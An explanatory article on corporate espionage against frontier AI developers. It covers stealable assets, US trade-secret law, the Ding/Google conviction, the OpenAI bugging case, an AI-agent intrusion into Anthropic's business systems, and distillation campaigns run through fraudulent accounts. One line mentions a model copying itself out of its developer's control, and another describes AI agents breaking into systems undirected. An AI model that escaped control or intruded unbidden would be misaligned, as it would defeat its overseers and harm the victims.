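# Corporate espionage and the modelling of security incidents in AI development races

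## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how theft differs from other leaks

Corporate espionage means obtaining a competitor's confidential information without permission for commercial gain, with or without a state's help. In artificial intelligence (AI), its main targets are frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. These developers spend enormous sums on research and computing power, and much of the result is files and know-how that someone else could copy. Researchers study the problem through court cases, the history of earlier technologies, interviews with security experts, mathematical models, and games in which people play companies and governments.

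Much of that work treats AI development as a race, in which two or more competitors try to reach some level of capability first and each expects to lose something if another gets there before it. The leader is the competitor currently ahead, and a laggard is one behind. The lead is the time a laggard would need to reach the leader's present capability. Measuring the lead in time is convenient for studying theft, because the amount by which a theft shortens the lead can be measured in the same unit.

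### What there is to take

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the computers to run them can use the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which gives a defender some chance of noticing a copy being transferred out. A developer can also keep the weights on a limited set of servers and let staff and customers use the model through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file. If the file gets out, nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

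Weights attract thieves because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are for an older generation of models, but they show how much a thief could save. To run the model, the thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but that matters little to someone who wants the model for one harmful purpose.

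Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. They are much harder to define and locate. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include everything from a prompting trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. A single insight often sits in the code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who developed it, so a thief who can't reach the code can try to learn the insight by talking to those people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their expert workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could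 leak through an overheard phone call.

A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen insight, but a thief without them could still sell it to someone who has them. The advantage from an insight can last weeks or years, depending on how soon a better technique replaces it or somebody else has the same idea.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are worth more than any single model, because a thief can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. A thief who stole this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have used the method to improve each language model it trained later.

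A rough calculation shows what such knowledge might be worth in a race. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If that rate holds, a laggard whose techniques are *t* months old needs 2^(*t*/8) times the leader's computing power to match it, or about 2.8 times for techniques a year old and 8 times for techniques two years old. A thief who obtained everything the leader had learned in those two years, and could use it, would remove the factor of eight. Real thefts would probably achieve less, because few thieves would get everything and much of the progress from 2012 to 2023 came from published research, which a laggard could read for free.

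Someone who steals a model's weights also gains some of the insights that went into them, though how many is disputed. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture and little else, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, which the thief could then ask it about. One commenter doubted that such questioning would work on current models, but thought the file format might reveal more than Banerjee suggested.

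Training data is bulky too (RAND repeated a rumour of more than ten terabytes for GPT-4), but developers collect much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can often get similar material without stealing. The exceptions are data that a developer commissioned or gathered from its own users. To profit from any of it, the thief must still pay for a training run. The method for selecting and cleaning the data, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class as an insight, may well be more valuable to a thief than the data itself. Ordinary text should stay useful longer than most techniques.

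Chip designs are engineering files that the designer shares with suppliers and the manufacturer. To use them, a thief needs software for the chips and access to one of the very few factories that can make chips so precisely. Data-centre designs, which cover the wiring, cooling and power supply for many thousands of chips, are easier to use because a builder can adapt them to chips bought elsewhere. Both kinds of design probably stay useful for years because hardware takes that long to plan and build, though each new generation of chips reduces their value.

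Plans and progress reports are the smallest asset. The date of the next training run, the number of chips set aside for it or a score on an internal test fits into one sentence, which may appear in budgets, chat messages and slides for executives. To use this information, a thief needs someone who can judge what it means, but no computers. The information also loses its value quickly, as a secret release date does by the day of the release.

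### Espionage, leaks and lawful transfer

A security incident is any event in which someone accesses, copies or exposes protected information or systems without authorisation, whatever the motive. Corporate espionage is narrower because it involves a competitor's secrets and commercial gain. Plenty of information also moves between developers without any incident, and US law defines the boundary fairly precisely.

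Under the U.S. Code, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Model weights, training methods, chip designs and business plans can all qualify. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The Code explicitly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from improper means.

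Several common routes therefore fall on the lawful side, or near it:

- **Publication.** A developer that publishes a method gives up the secret, and anyone may use it.
- **Reverse engineering.** This means working out how a product functions by examining it. The American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017) describes the practice as uniformly accepted, even where the product contains trade secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reproduce. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, sits awkwardly between reverse engineering and theft.
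- **Accidents.** Employees let things slip at conferences and parties. An outsider who merely overhears them is unlikely to have committed a crime, but one who realises in time that a trade secret has arrived by mistake, and uses it anyway, can face a civil suit.
- **Whistleblowing.** An employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, in order to report a suspected violation of law, has immunity. The immunity does not cover giving the same file to a newspaper.

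The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes of trade secret theft. In both, the offender must knowingly take, copy, receive or pass on a trade secret without authorisation. Attempts and conspiracies also count. The crimes differ mainly in whom the offender means to help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
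|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner; the offender must intend an economic benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one; the offender must intend or know of the benefit, which need not be economic |
| Harm to the owner | The offender must intend it or know it will follow | No such requirement |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or meant for it | No such requirement |
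| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greatest | $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greatest |

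The foreign bodies in the right-hand column are those that a government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, so theft for an independent foreign company is ordinary trade-secret theft. An activist who steals weights and posts them online may commit neither offence, because theft of trade secrets requires an intended economic benefit. Prosecutors could still use other laws, such as the one against computer intrusion. A developer's internal tools are probably protected even if it never sells them. An appeal court held that the theft offence covered only secrets tied to products that the owner sold or meant to sell, but Congress then widened the wording to include products and services "used in" commerce.

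### The engineer who remembers

Suppose an engineer spends two years on a training method at one developer, then joins a rival. She takes no files, but she remembers the method.

An employee who changes jobs can take her general skill with her. According to *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, a page from an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, a trade secret must contain some element that sets it apart from what is generally known, and novelty helps courts to separate a secret from an employee's ordinary knowledge and experience. The American Bar Association notes in a handbook on the Act that a person can steal a trade secret simply by memorising it. If the employee remembers a specific recipe that her former employer kept secret, and she owes that employer a duty of secrecy, using the recipe in her new job can make her liable even if she took no documents. For a criminal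 conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove the knowledge and intent that the offence requires.

Her old employer will find it hard to stop her from moving. Under the federal civil statute, a court may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions it sets must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not on what the person knows alone. Some courts have gone further under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which FindLaw describes as a ground for keeping a former employee out of a job where she could not avoid using a secret she had memorised. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), have argued in court that California, where OpenAI and several of its main competitors are based, does not recognise the doctrine.

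The new employer is in an even safer position. In 2025 the AI company xAI sued OpenAI, citing eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed this first complaint in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The amended complaint focused on a job interview. xAI alleged that OpenAI had asked a senior xAI engineer to present a past project, and that his slides were labelled confidential and contained details of xAI's training recipes.

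Lin rejected this too, in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 15 June 2026). She held that asking a candidate about earlier work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't by itself amount to encouraging theft. xAI had also offered too little to show that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. Even if they had known, passive receipt would not have been enough, because acquiring a secret in the legal sense requires active conduct. The ruling decided only whether xAI's allegations could support a case, not whether anyone passed on a secret. If the suit had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what it heard. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, ranks proof of use among the hardest questions in such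 cases.

So the legal line between theft and other leaks depends largely on what people knew and intended. But a recipe shortens the leader's lead by the same amount whether a new hire remembers it or brings it on a stolen drive, and most transfers through memory will not appear in court records.

### Who steals, and why

Rival firms want techniques, plans and sometimes customers to help them compete, but they also have the most to lose in court and already gain a good deal through lawful hiring. States may want the same things for military or economic advantage, and the most capable states can mount operations far beyond a company's means (RAND sorts attackers into five classes by capability). Criminals look for something to sell or hold for ransom. Ideologues may want to publish a model because they think it should be free to all. Other people sell access, such as an employee who takes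 a bribe or a hacker who breaks into a network and leaves the stealing to a customer. They needn't understand AI. Banerjee adds the unusual case of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.

Banerjee argues that a thief would make little money by running a model from stolen weights and charging for it. A thief such as the Russian state lacks the stock of AI chips and the economies of scale of a company like OpenAI, so it would have to charge more for the same product. A stolen model that its developer hadn't yet released might sell for a while, but the developer could respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. Selling access publicly would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service.

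Banerjee considers selling the file to another government only somewhat better. A buyer might pay $100 million or more, but perhaps not if models that anyone can download are just a few months behind. The remaining option is to use the model privately. Banerjee sees the largest gain in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made its developer's researchers five times as productive, a laggard that secretly ran a stolen copy could hope for a similar boost. The other use he describes is stripping out a model's safety training and using the model for surveillance or weapons work.

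The argument is informal, and Banerjee calls the post hastily written. It seems weakest for a thief with plenty of chips and a home market that the original developer can't or won't serve, since nobody would undercut the thief there. For most other thieves the reasoning holds up well, and it implies that they have strong reasons to hide the thefts that matter most to a race.

### Knowing how far and knowing how

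A spy can steal knowledge of a rival's progress, such as its latest test scores or the date of its next training run, and knowledge of the techniques behind that progress. Progress reports contain mostly the first kind and algorithmic insights mostly the second. Stolen weights give the thief the rival's capability directly, and by testing them the thief also learns how far the rival had got when it made them.

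If a laggard's spies report that it is nine months behind, the gap stays the same, but the laggard's behaviour may change. It might cut safety testing to catch up, or decide that the race is lost and slow down. A leader that learns it is comfortably ahead might take more care, or less. If the spies instead steal a training method, the laggard can build the leader's present system sooner, and the lead shrinks whether or not anyone changes their mind about risk.

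Mathematical models of races distinguish between learning about a rival's capability and stealing it. In one group of models, competitors learn each other's capability, and the modeller works out how much risk each then chooses to run. In another, theft moves the laggard forward, and the modeller examines what happens once the lead is shorter. Results from the first group can't simply be applied to the second.

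In practice, intelligence about a rival's progress often also helps a lagging developer catch up. If the developer learns that a rival has succeeded with a certain type of model, it also learns that the approach works, which can save it months on dead ends.

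## Court cases and disclosed breaches

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft from a frontier developer so far. He took know-how about the chips and data centres Google uses to train its models, but no model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, and both sides are appealing. The other main cases since 2023 rest on charges that no jury has yet heard, a lawsuit that a judge dismissed, and what companies and their staff have said about breaches.

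### How Ding took the files

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a statement from the day after the verdict, reports that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's Tensor Processing Units (the AI chips it designs for itself), its systems based on graphics processing units (the more common kind of AI chip), a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

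Other figures for the same theft vary widely. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files when they first charged Ding in March 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The 2,000-odd pages are the ones among those 14,000 that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

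Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google had software to detect confidential files leaving its network. But a member of its security team testified that copying this way removed details the software relied on, such as the authors' identifiers and the original folder, according to an account of the trial in the magazine The Wire China.

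Ding made his first uploads in May 2022, the same month he first spoke by video to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. That August the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether the library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. This is only partly right in law, because a trade secret can still be protected after someone memorises it, and Ding had not left Google.

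In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded a company, Zhisuan, telling investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted him, and in November he pitched Zhisuan on stage in Beijing. Google thought he was in California because an intern was swiping his badge at the office.

### How Google found out

Google's security staff nearly caught Ding on their own. In early December 2023 they noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. When an investigator called him on 8 December, Ding denied having another job. He signed a declaration that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

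About three weeks later, someone outside the company, who has not been publicly identified, told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access within an hour, and investigators found hundreds of other uploads in his laptop's logs. Google contacted the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next day, one day before his flight to Beijing.

Google's logs had held the evidence for up to 19 months. According to testimony reported by The Wire China, those logs capture about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity every day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records 6 million events. Google's staff had no reason to look closely at one engineer's share of that data. If Ding had skipped the public pitch, he would probably have been in Beijing before anyone looked again, and there might have been no case.

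### What the jury had to find, and what the judge undid

Prosecutors divided the secrets into seven categories and charged both crimes for each. The economic espionage counts depended on whether Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that these counts did not require the Chinese government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News Service reported.

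Most of the evidence of intent concerned what Ding hoped to do with Zhisuan. In his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. According to the Justice Department, he also meant to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, and an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

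The dates troubled Chhabria because Ding had finished uploading by about April 2023, while the clearest signs that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, the prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan from the start. They also cited his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, but Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. In August he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts and upheld the theft convictions, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. In the ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

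Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports one of $2,500.

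The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times's *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement giving it a 7 percent stake. Both could be true if no money changed hands. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

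Ding's actions may not have shortened Google's lead at all. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the documents.

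That witness was working for Ding, but some people with no stake in the trial had similar doubts about how well Ding's experience would transfer. One company that interviewed him worried that Google's infrastructure was so self-contained that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. An investment firm turned down a pitch by Ding and Rongshu's chairman because it left out too many technical points. But the FBI intervened before Ding could move to China and start building, so the trial can't settle what a working team with the same documents and a few thousand chips would have achieved.

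### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it used its own models to examine the device and identify the employee who had planted it. It fired him and went to the FBI, and on 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer and US permanent resident.

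Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. A jury could convict him without finding that the conversations contained trade secrets or that he meant to pass them to anyone.

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked AI chatbots how to build a continuous recorder, trigger it by speech and encrypt its memory card. He had also asked about meeting rooms and calendars, and somebody found an unattended bag in another room containing his wallet and a device similar to the hidden microphone, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). According to the court filing described in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), investigators later found hundreds of audio files on his personal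 computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, some about its partnerships and capabilities, and he had sorted them by date and renamed them by content. The filing also mentions AI-generated transcripts and uploads to Dropbox, an online storage service.

According to the same filing, Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. One was a member of the royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, as Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. When he was arrested, he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi consulate offered to post his entire bond. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. They attribute the family's trip to his wife's immigration status and point out that he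 was about to start parental leave.

Nobody has charged Alfozan with economic espionage or stealing trade secrets. In October the attorney general called the affair an attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications, and the director of national intelligence connected it with the AI race. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But one prosecutor said at the bail hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. These statements are compatible, because an engineer can possess a trade secret without prosecutors being able to show that he stole it.

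Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October but released him in November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Prosecutors could still add charges.

OpenAI has said it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement gives little information about what the recordings could be worth to a competitor. Executives in a meeting are more likely to discuss plans, partners and progress than the details of training methods, so a recording would mainly help a rival learn how far OpenAI had got.

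### Intrusions from outside

Ding had a staff account at Google, and Alfozan worked in the building he is accused of bugging. Outsiders have also got into developers' systems, though apparently into less sensitive parts.

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Cathedral said the agents got in through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. The news site eSecurity Planet reported both accounts in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*.

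The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said that it had followed the standards of security research. Either way, the intrusion looks like a demonstration rather than corporate espionage, because Cathedral announced it and nobody has accused Cathedral of working for a competitor. The route is more worrying, because even a developer that guards its weights carefully depends on suppliers' software for its everyday business.

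An earlier breach at OpenAI exposed more technical material. A hacker stole details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI trains and stores its models. Mezha.Media's *Хакер викрав секрети OpenAI, але компанія вирішила не розповідати про інцидент публічно* (2024), a Ukrainian news report, attributes this account to two people familiar with the matter. Such a forum could well contain algorithmic insights, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the hacker read or did with it.

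When AI agents break into another company's systems without anyone directing them to, that is a security incident but not espionage, because nobody set out to obtain a competitor's secrets. One such case, in July 2026, involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When one developer sues another

A company that suspects a rival of espionage can sue without first persuading a prosecutor. The most prominent such suit since 2025 is xAI's against OpenAI, which Judge Rita Lin dismissed in June 2026 without letting xAI try again.

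xAI's suit against OpenAI failed on a problem common to such cases. A developer can search its own logs to learn which files an employee copied, but it can't search a rival's computers to learn whether the files arrived, who read them or whether anyone used them. Even Ding's prosecutors, who had a search warrant and his messages, could not show that the secrets had reached anyone else. A suing company usually has much less evidence when it files its complaint, and if the judge dismisses the suit, there is no trial at which the facts might come out. The ruling for OpenAI is therefore weak evidence about what xAI's former employees did or didn't take with them.

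### The cases side by side

| Case | What the person took | Who took it | Who stood to benefit | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs, software for running many chips together | Insider | His own start-up; also Chinese state bodies, according to prosecutors | A tip from outside after he pitched to investors |
| Recordings at OpenAI, 2026 (awaiting trial) | Conversations about partnerships and capabilities, according to prosecutors | Insider, according to prosecutors | Unknown | Security staff found the device |
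| OpenAI staff forum, by April 2023 | Discussions of new technology | Outside hacker | Unknown | The company told staff; two people later told the press |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, 2026 | Access to salary records and internal messages, according to Cathedral; customer details, according to Anthropic | Security start-up using AI agents | No competitor, as far as anyone has alleged | Cathedral announced it |
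| xAI against OpenAI (dismissed) | Training recipes and other secrets, according to xAI | Former employees and a job candidate, according to xAI | OpenAI, according to xAI | xAI sued |

Ding's case is the only one in which a jury has found that a theft took place. The table contains no confirmed operation by a state, although states are the attackers developers have most reason to fear, and no confirmed case of one developer paying someone to steal from another. Neither gap is very reassuring, because a competent intelligence service would avoid nearly everything that got Ding caught.

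No row contains model weights either. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that experts write for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true in early December 2026. Google's engineer took designs and software documents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that their 2026 incidents did not involve weights, as far as they know. (Accusations of distillation concern a model's answers, which a rival can collect without ever holding the weights.)

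The finding is compatible with RAND's count of one or two leading models leaked by 2024. A leak can happen without a break-in. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, spread across the internet in 2023 after Meta gave them to approved researchers outside the company.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate from these cases

Dividing the number of known thefts by the number of years underestimates the rate of theft, because a theft is counted only if the victim notices it and somebody then makes it public. If *d* is the chance that the victim notices a theft and *r* is the chance that a noticed theft becomes public, each public case represents 1/(*d* × *r*) actual thefts on average. If victims notice a fifth of thefts and half of those become public, there are ten thefts for every public one. If both chances are 90%, there are only about 1.2. The public cases alone don't show which of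 these ratios is closer to the truth.

The same arithmetic applies to the absence of confirmed weight thefts. If thieves had stolen a frontier model's weights five times, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five would have stayed secret is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If the chance of exposure were 50%, it would be about 3%. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore good evidence against a series of thefts that victims would probably have noticed and disclosed, but poor evidence against a few careful ones.

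Google's experience suggests that *d* can be low even at a company with enormous technical resources. *d* probably also varies between thieves. Ding advertised his link with Google to a room of investors, so he was far more likely to be exposed than someone who used the same files quietly inside an established company. A defender is also more likely to notice a transfer of weights than secrets shared in conversation.

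As for *r*, OpenAI's leaders told employees and the board about the forum breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024. They didn't report it to the FBI. According to Mezha.Media, they made these decisions because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed him to be a private individual with no link to a foreign government. These reasons are understandable, but a company that applies them will stay silent about the kind of theft that matters to a race, because a stolen training technique contains no customer data and a victim often can't tell at first whether a hacker is working for someone else.

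Prosecutors add a further filter by choosing which cases to bring and which crimes to charge. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. According to The Wire China, Ding's case was exactly the kind the department then wanted, because it involved brazen conduct and critical technology. Such cases can also take years of work and end without a conviction. In July 2026 the department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Chinese company Pangang Group. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a note by the law firm Sidley, describes the criminal courts as often the hardest and most resource-intensive place to get a result, and suggests civil suits and economic measures as alternatives. The sanctions on MiraclePlus are one such economic measure, which the State Department could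 impose without a trial.

Counting by criminal charge would be misleading too. A list of convictions for AI-related economic espionage would have had one entry in January 2026 and none by the end of August, though the appeal could restore it. The list would omit the OpenAI recordings, because prosecutors have charged only the interception. Overcounting is also possible, since officials may announce a threat to national security before they have evidence of one.

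All five cases also come from the United States. Thefts from Chinese developers, or by American agencies, would be unlikely to come to light in a US court. A rise in the number of cases from one year to the next does not necessarily mean that theft is becoming more common. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the recorder to an employee, and if other developers use AI to search their logs in the same way, they will find more insiders even if theft has not increased.

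## Copying a model by training on its answers

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, which lets it copy some of what that model does without breaking into anything. Unlike most theft, distillation leaves the victim with a full record, because the victim's own model writes every answer. Developers who suspect distillation can therefore give unusually exact figures for its scale, but they have much more trouble showing what their rivals gained.

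### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. A company that distils a competitor's model usually works in four steps:

1. It collects questions or tasks in an area where its student is weak, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher automatically, through the interface that the teacher's developer sells to customers.
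3. It throws out the bad answers and puts the rest into a uniform format.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece, so that the student becomes more likely to answer similar questions in the same way.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found their paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents for a November 2026 report, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

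A student model learns more from an answer that includes the teacher model's reasoning. Developers often hide that reasoning from customers, so distillers prompt the teacher to write out, step by step, how someone might have reached a finished answer. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's work or create training tasks.

The student's developer doesn't get the teacher's weights and can't learn from the answers how the teacher was trained. The developer needs a capable model to start from and its own computers to train and run it. It also has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student, not a rival's model, has to make these attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing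 power at this stage.

Training on a teacher model's answers may copy some things by accident. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes that if the teacher can recite parts of its private training data, a student trained on its answers will see some of that data too. According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards are less likely to carry over. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) mainly argues that a student that matches its teacher on one test may still lack some of the teacher's abilities that the test doesn't cover.

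### What developers found in their logs

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about the Chinese developer DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid where requests came from. According to the passages quoted in The News, DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect answers from American models for distillation.

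Anthropic followed on 23 February with a much more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext reported that Anthropic, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

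| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions targeted | Link to the developer, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
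| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data and infrastructure; the timing fitted its product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by AI agents | Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of unrelated customers.

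The traffic looks ordinary because it is spread over so many accounts. The figures for Alibaba work out at about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

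Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions and a sample prompt but not the logs. Withholding the logs is understandable, since they contain customers' data and distillers could learn from them what to avoid. But Anthropic also had an interest in its conclusions being accepted, because it used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It did say that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

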